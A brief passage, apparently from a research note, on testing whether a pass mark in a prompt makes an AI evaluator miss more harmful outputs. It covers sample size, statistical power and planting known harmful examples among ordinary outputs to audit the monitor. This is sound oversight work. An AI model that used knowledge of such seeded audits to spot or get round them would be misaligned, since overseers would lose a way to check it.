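To measure whether a pass mark in the prompt changes how many harmful outputs the evaluator misses, the overseer needs outputs already known to be harmful. Having the evaluator judge about 200 of them both with and without the pass mark would give roughly an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 90% to 80% in the share it catches. If only 1% of real outputs are harmful, people would have to read about 20,000 to find that many, so planting known examples among ordinary outputs would take less work.
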